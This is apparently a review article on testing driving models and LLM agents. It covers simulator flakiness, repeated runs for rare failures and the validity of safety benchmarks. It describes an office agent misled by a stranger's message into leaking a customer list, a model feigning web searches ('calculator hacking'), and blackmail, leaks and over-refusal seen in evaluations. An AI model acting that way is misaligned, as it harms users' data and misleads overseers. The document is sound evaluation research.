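Offline failures look like a reliable warning partly because the cars failed online so often. In the 2019 study, Autumn failed 46 of its 50 online tests. If its 24 offline failures had been a random selection of the 50 scenarios, there would have been about a 6% chance that it failed all 24 online as well. For Chauffeur the chance was about 0.1%, so its offline failures did help predict its online failures.

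Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of limits. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated the offline limit for a car that travels at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. The car covers 22.5 metres, and

22.5 × sin(2.5°) ≈ 0.98 metres

This fits a car that turns 2.5 degrees off course once and then drives straight. If the front wheels stay 2.5 degrees off the whole way, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles follows a curve and drifts about 4 metres, so the offline limit would be far too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts, but that offline testing still gives more optimistic results than online testing.

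The simulated images are another possible source of error. To check them, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated scenarios with stretches of real video that needed similar steering. They treated the results as consistent if a model's average error differed by no more than 2.5 degrees between the two. That is as large as the pass mark, so a model could pass on the real images and fail on the simulated ones, and its results would still count as consistent.

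Chauffeur's average error was about 1.4 degrees on the real test video, but its errors on simulated and real images differed by about 2 degrees on average. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the simulated images had produced the larger error. The comparison between offline and online testing is still fair, because both used the same simulator, but the failure counts say little about how often these models would leave a real lane. (The study also lists 0.058 as the root mean squared error that Udacity reported for Chauffeur, which supports the suspicion that DeepTest mislabelled its figure of 0.06.)

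### How small errors add up

In one scenario, the model's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. The stored images show the road as it looks from a correctly steered car, so a mistake on one image has no effect on the next. In the online test, a small mistake moves the car, which changes the camera's view, and the model has to steer from the car's new position.

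Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h points 1 degree too far to the left. It drifts about 15 centimetres every second and is a metre off centre after seven seconds. A second car that alternates between pointing 1 degree left and 1 degree right stays close to the centre, although the average size of its error is the same. A third car might start like the first but steer back when it gets too close to the lane marking. An offline test can't measure this recovery, because none of the stored images show the road from 80 centimetres off centre.

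Recovery also explains how a model with large offline errors can drive well, as *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* found. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, that study improved the match between offline and online results by adding images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. These images are closer to what a car sees when it has gone off course.

Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule, for Chauffeur on certain straight roads, correctly predicted agreement only 71% of the time. The rules also differed between models. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed 95% of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur, which steered badly on curves in both tests. Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing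 to be sufficient when a network's answers don't affect its later inputs, as in a system that only warns the driver.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella extended an earlier comparison to a physical, radio-controlled car and got a more favourable result. Offline failures agreed with failures of the whole system, both in simulation and on the physical car, when the comparison focused on the site just before the failure and used similar-looking images and accurate labels. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the steering errors that take a car off the road should show up when the model is tested on images from just before it leaves. But a tester can choose those images only after learning where the car failed, so offline testing seems better at explaining a known failure than at predicting a new one.

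*Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of virtual and physical tests of driving systems, likens testing the model alone to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. Developers can test the model alone to reject a badly trained one before running simulations.

### When the simulator changes the result

Online tests have their own weakness, because the same car in the same scenario doesn't always behave the same way. For *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. The results varied between runs in 40 of the scenarios (31.3%). In one, the test car met a red car at a four-way junction. On some runs it passed safely, on others it hit the red car, and on others neither car could move.

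A follow-up by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that results varied in 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6%). The follow-up used different scenarios and newer versions of the simulator and the driving system, so the increase doesn't mean that CARLA got worse. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, results varied in none of 200 scenarios in the first study and 3 of 1,000 in the second.

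These figures include any change in the number of violations, so a scenario counts as flaky if the car has one collision on one run and two on another, even though it fails both times. They therefore overstate how often the verdict changes between pass and fail. But ten runs often miss rare variation.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) counted only tests that passed on some runs and failed on others. These made up 1% to 74% of tests across five combinations of simulator and driving system, with the lowest share where the car only had to stay in its lane. A third is therefore not a typical rate for driving simulators.

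Running each scenario several times and keeping the worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running it once. Part of the increase comes from giving each scenario more chances to fail. Some of the extra failures may be impossible on a real road. On one rerun of an otherwise uneventful scenario, the car suddenly left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

Small differences can grow into large ones. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that paths in repeated CARLA runs could differ from the average by up to 59 centimetres. The paths stayed within 1 centimetre of the average only when the computer used no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

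Osikowicz and colleagues compared pairs of runs step by step to find where they first differed. In 217 of 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs differed within the first three observations, which the researchers attribute to how the simulator sets up a scenario. They also report that the similarity between runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. This figure makes the runs look less alike than they were, because it is the product of the similarities of all 480 observations and actions in those 12 seconds. If each were 99.5% similar, the product would be about 9%.

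### Using several simulators

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a short road with three bends on which the same model stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. Their tool, MultiSim, searches for failures by running each test in more than one simulator and favouring tests on which the simulators agree. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators they used. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% when they searched with a single simulator.

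When simulators agree on a failure, it is less likely that a quirk of one simulator caused it. However, simulators can share a mistake, just as DeepXplore's networks could all misclassify the same image. A failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real, if only that simulator models the relevant physics properly. Sorokin and colleagues' approach is a good way to decide which failures to investigate first, but a safety tester shouldn't discard the rest.

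### From single replies to agents

Grading a language model's reply to a single prompt is like an offline driving test. Testing the model as an agent is like an online test, because each tool call affects what the model reads next.

An agent may never receive a harmful request in the form that a single-reply test uses. Suppose an office agent is working through a backlog of messages, and one from a stranger asks for the customer list "as agreed". The agent finds the list and sends it. Each step is ordinary office work, but the model might well have refused if somebody had directly asked it to leak private data.

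An agent could also behave more safely than the same model does in a single reply. A model might agree in a chat to explain how to close an account, but when using tools as an agent, it might discover that the account belongs to somebody else and stop. So although offline tests of steering were nearly always more lenient than tests of the whole system, there is no reason to expect the same of single-reply tests of language models.

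To find out how well single replies predict an agent's behaviour, a tester should give the same model the same harmful goals in both settings and count the four combinations of results, as Ul Haq and colleagues did. Comparing only the overall refusal rates can be misleading, as in this invented example with 100 goals:

| | Agent refuses | Agent carries out the task |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses in chat | 80 | 10 |
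| Model helps in chat | 10 | 0 |

The model refused 90% of the goals both in chat and as an agent, so the chat test predicted the agent's overall refusal rate but not which goals it would refuse. The agent carried out 10 of the 90 goals that the model refused in chat and none of the 10 that it helped with. A tester who tried only those last 10 on the agent would have missed every goal that it carried out.

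Errors can add up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 40 steps is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

An agent's earlier steps affect its later ones. After breaking a rule, it may treat the rule as less important, or it may notice the mistake and undo it. Testers can't work out either effect from single replies.

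A compromise that takes less work is to stop a recording of an agent's work partway and ask the model for the next action. The material is realistic, but the test has the same gap as the stored road images, because a recording of a careful agent won't contain the situations that a careless one creates for itself. Adding recordings in which something has already gone wrong, such as a deleted file or a false statement to the user, would serve the same purpose as the side cameras.

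### Simulated tools and users

Testing an agent on real customers and bank accounts is dangerous, like testing a steering model in traffic, so testers simulate the customers and accounts, as Petri's auditor does. The simulation has to be realistic, and stable enough for testers to tell what caused a failure.

When a language model plays the user, two runs can differ because the agent chose a different action or because the simulated user wrote a different message. Only the agent's variation is part of the system that developers will release. Testers can identify the source by comparing the runs step by step, as Osikowicz and colleagues did. The first difference came from the agent if it is in an action, and from the simulation if it is in a tool result or a user's message. Replaying recorded tool results removes the simulation's variation, but only until the agent makes a call that isn't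 in the recording.

Real tools can also behave differently from run to run. In *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated tests for 36 web services of the kind that agents often call, and ran the tests 100 times. For 31 of the services, they found flaky tests, whose results can change between runs even when the code doesn't. The most common causes included differences in the computer environment, messages that changed from run to run, and data left over from earlier requests.

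Leftover data is a particular risk with agents, because a file or email from one run can change what the agent does on the next. Osikowicz and colleagues had a similar problem with MetaDrive, which did not reset properly between scenarios until they restarted the environment each time. Agent testers should likewise start every run from a fresh copy of the files, accounts and messages.

Running a scenario with different models as the user, or with both simulated and real software in an isolated environment, is like using several driving simulators. If the agent leaks data with every model, the failure is less likely to depend on one model's odd phrasing. A leak that occurs with only one model still deserves attention, because real users also phrase things oddly.

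### How many runs does a rare failure need?

A majority vote is a poor way to combine repeated runs when the failure is rare. Suppose an agent does something harmful on 5% of runs of a scenario, and the runs are independent. If a tester runs the scenario three times and reports a problem only when at least two runs are harmful, the chance of reporting it is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Kahani and Bagherzadeh used a vote of this kind to detect planted faults in agent workflows. It suits faults that change the result nearly every time, but for rare harm, adding more runs makes the vote even less sensitive:

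| Runs | Chance that most runs are harmful | Chance that at least one run is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 43% |
| 59 | Practically zero | 95% |

A majority vote shows what the agent usually does, and this agent is usually harmless. A safety tester who wants to know whether it ever causes harm needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful run, and should investigate every harmful run that occurs.

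Reporting every harmful run increases false alarms. If the simulation or the automated judge wrongly produces a harmful result on 1% of runs, 59 runs of a perfectly safe agent have about a 45% chance of including at least one false alarm. Somebody has to read the flagged runs, though there will usually be only a few. A majority vote would remove these false alarms, but also nearly all of the real failures.

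A few runs without harm are only weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent causes no harm in ten runs, its true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as 26%, because an agent with that rate would complete ten harmless runs about 5% of the time. By the same standard, after 59 harmless runs the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Repeating one scenario also gives no information about the others. Suppose an agent is harmful half the time in one tenth of scenarios and never in the rest, so it is harmful in 5% of runs on average. If a tester picks one scenario at random and runs it 59 times, there is a 90% chance that it is one where the agent is never harmful. If the tester instead runs 59 randomly chosen scenarios once each, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful run. Running many scenarios once each is therefore better for discovering failures, and repeating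 a scenario is better for measuring how often a known failure occurs.

For driving simulators, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a preliminary check of at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. This is a sensible way to find out how flaky a simulator is, but ten runs are too few to rule out rare harm in any one scenario.

Teams can run fewer tests if software predicts which ones are worth running. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) predicted from the shape of a road whether a car would leave it. Their best model found 80% of the unsafe tests, so a team that relied on it would skip the other 20%. It did worse when they trained it on one driving program and used it on another. A tool that selects tests for agents might need new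 training data for each new model.

Shortening a test that triggers a failure can make the failure easier to reproduce. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) worked with a lift control system and a small robot that behaved differently from run to run. They removed parts of a failing test, ran the rest several times, and used statistics to check that the same kind of failure still occurred. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random variation. The same approach could reduce a long agent session to the few messages and tool results that lead to a harmful action.

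Very rare failures are still impractical to find by repeating runs. If an agent causes harm once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If users start a million runs a day, that harm would occur about 100 times a day.

Driving tests usually record how close the car came to a collision as well as whether it had one, which gives more information from each run. Testers of agents could also count near misses, such as opening a customer's payment details without using them, or drafting a harmful email and then deleting it. Near misses should be more common than completed harm, so measuring them would take fewer runs. But a model that often comes close to harm and stops may be safer than one that rarely comes close but never stops when it does, so testers would first have to check that near misses predict actual harm.

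## Do LLM safety benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Critics of neuron coverage asked whether the score rose when a test suite got better, and whether it also rose for unrelated reasons. The same questions apply to LLM safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety score should change when the property it is meant to measure changes, and not for other reasons.

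Psychologists, who also have to measure things that nobody can observe directly, distinguish several kinds of validity. Four of them matter most here:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers every important part of the property | A self-harm test has only direct requests for methods, and no conversations in which a user's distress emerges slowly |
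| Convergent | The score agrees with other tests of the same property | Two refusal tests rank the same models in different orders |
| Discriminant | The score does not follow a different property | A test of social bias gives its best scores to the models that reason best |
| Predictive | The score forecasts behaviour in use | A model deceives less than its predecessor in tests, but deceives users more often after release |

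Benchmark designers often leave these questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., November 2025) used 29 reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced LLM benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including many safety tests.

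Several of its recommendations apply directly to safety benchmarks. Designers should state what their definition of a property excludes, score the parts of a broad property separately, and check whether answer formats or general skills affect the results. They should also read the failures to see whether the model really lacked the property.

### Tests of the same property often disagree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into four kinds of capability, such as reasoning, and seven safety properties, such as refusal, bias and privacy, based on what each benchmark's designers said it measured. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the middle one, and four whose scores depended too much on answer format. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between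 the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

Benchmarks of the same capability agreed with each other much more than benchmarks of the same safety property did. Their average correlation was 0.29 higher, and 0.38 higher among models released since October 2024. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero.

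Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers, using a model from educational testing in which the chance of passing an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the strength of the tested model's trait and b is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they checked whether giving each model two separate values of θ predicted its answers better than one shared value. Separate values helped more for two benchmarks of the same safety property (a gain of 0.032 in AUROC) than for two of the same capability (0.012).

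Two refusal benchmarks can disagree without either being bad. One may use plain requests and the other jailbreaks, and a model can handle one much better than the other. But a developer who reports only one of these scores as "refusal" is claiming too much.

In bias benchmarks, gender and race scores from the same benchmark ranked models similarly, but gender scores from different benchmarks often did not. The average correlation was 0.72 higher within a benchmark than across benchmarks. A good gender score is therefore better evidence of how the model handles that benchmark's format than of how gender-biased it is in general.

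BBQ's accuracy score, a popular measure of bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. For example, a model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that it was the only bias benchmark from their collection that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

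They also conclude that a shared score format predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept does, especially when an LLM does the grading, but the evidence for this is weaker. The comparison covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Every benchmark with an LLM judge tested refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks had an LLM judge, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of using an LLM judge from the effect of testing refusal.

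Tests of agents disagree too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. One of these, R-Judge, shows a model records of agents at work and asks whether each is unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

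2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### Do safety scores mainly follow capability?

Larger models usually do better on reasoning tests. If their safety scores rise for the same reason, the increase is not evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. (This is not the Ren group that studied coverage in language models.) They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated how this score correlated with various safety benchmarks, with every safety score arranged so that higher meant safer:

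| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (matching human preferences) | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval (fair decisions) | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table behave like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

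The formula for a score can create the link. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and result, and lower is better. Suppose model A is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time, while model B is always certain and is right 95% of the time:

- Model A: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
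- Model B: 0.95 × 0² + 0.05 × 1² = 0.05

Model B gets the better Brier score even though it is overconfident and model A is perfectly calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

Later studies have mostly found weaker correlations, though they used different benchmarks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose harmful tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Wang and colleagues found that models with more academic knowledge were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models but only −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. The correlation between academic knowledge and resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 among the 21 models and 0.34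 among the 40.

Recent models' scores for capability and avoiding harm show the same separation on *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability, but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

The 2024 warning therefore applies to particular benchmarks, not to safety scores in general. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a randomly generated score would also have a low correlation.

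A model can also score as safe because it is incapable. AgentHarm, which Wang and colleagues also ran, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, got the best safety score. If a later version attempted harmful tasks just as often but was better at using tools, its safety score would fall.

### Do scores predict behaviour after release?

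Evidence on this is thin. The best comes from a study at OpenAI by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which compared forecasts with what models did in ChatGPT. The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
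3. Have a language model grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share that it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They applied the method to earlier models retrospectively.

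They also checked how well an ordinary safety test predicted the same outcomes. OpenAI's system cards report results on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these results predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time. Both percentages would fit as few as 13 comparisons, so neither is precise, but this is direct and unfavourable evidence about a published safety score. A model can improve on the hardest prompts while getting worse on the ordinary ones that make up most of its use.

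The simulation's forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of "no change" would probably also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that simple forecast on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average accuracy was no better. Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, which developers most need to know about, the simulation did better on 8.

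The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

The forecast and observed rates both depend on the same grader, so if it misses a subtle kind of deception, the two rates can match perfectly and both be far too low. The method also can't detect very rare failures, and neither can repeating an agent's runs.

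OpenAI says it has used the method to find blind spots in its traditional tests and to inform decisions about releases. Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With it, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less.

### What an imperfect score is good for

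Developers can use a flawed score to catch regressions, which are changes that make a system worse. A benchmark that is too easy is too easy both before and after a change, so a sudden drop in the score still needs an explanation. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose unreleased version fell from 8.5 to 2.9 out of 10 in reviewers' ratings over seven weeks, while the released version's ratings stayed flat. The ratings measured quality, not safety. The fault never reached users, but nobody recorded whether the ratings prompted the repair.

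Most benchmark articles leave out the statistics needed to catch a regression. Suppose a model fails 9 of 440 prompts and its successor fails 18. If the two results came from separate random sets of prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt can be more sensitive. If the successor repeats all nine old failures and adds nine new ones, all nine changes are for the worse. The probability of that would be 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, if changes in either direction were equally likely.

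An imperfect score can also rank models on a narrow property. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for academic knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the result doesn't support ranking models on overall safety.

An unsafe result on a benchmark can be informative even when a safe one isn't. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help somebody build weapons. A model that answers most of the questions correctly has that knowledge, but a model that scores low may either lack it or have declined to answer. When Desai and colleagues ran the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Refusing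 may be good behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Training towards the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies it to both benchmarks and the reward signals used in training. Optimising for either can raise the score without improving the property the score is meant to measure.

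This can happen even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, all of which would fail on 5% of harmful prompts, and tests each on 200 of these prompts. Each version would fail ten times on average, but by chance the best of the ten will typically fail only about six times, or 3%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the model's failure rate will seem 40% lower than it is. Testing the chosen version on new prompts would remove this bias.

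Repeated use of a benchmark has a similar effect across a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* notes that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark, even if everyone acts in good faith. The benchmark may also no longer distinguish between the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were close together.

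Training a model directly on a safety score can move the harm to behavior the score doesn't measure. The easiest way to raise a refusal score is to refuse more often. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on refusal tests tended to do worse on tests of answering harmless requests (a correlation of −0.42). That pattern across models doesn't prove that training on refusal caused the worse results, but it is a good reason to report both scores.

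If a safety score rises with capability, a company can raise it by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have tried to prevent this by agreeing to compare safety methods only on the same model, but that later researchers often ignore such norms.

New prompts can show how much of a benchmark improvement extends to prompts the model wasn't trained for. Suppose a model fails on 10% of a benchmark's prompts and on 10% of new prompts that other people have written to the same specification. After training, it fails on 1% of the benchmark and 7% of the new prompts. Its failure rate has fallen by nine percentage points on the benchmark but by only three on the new prompts.
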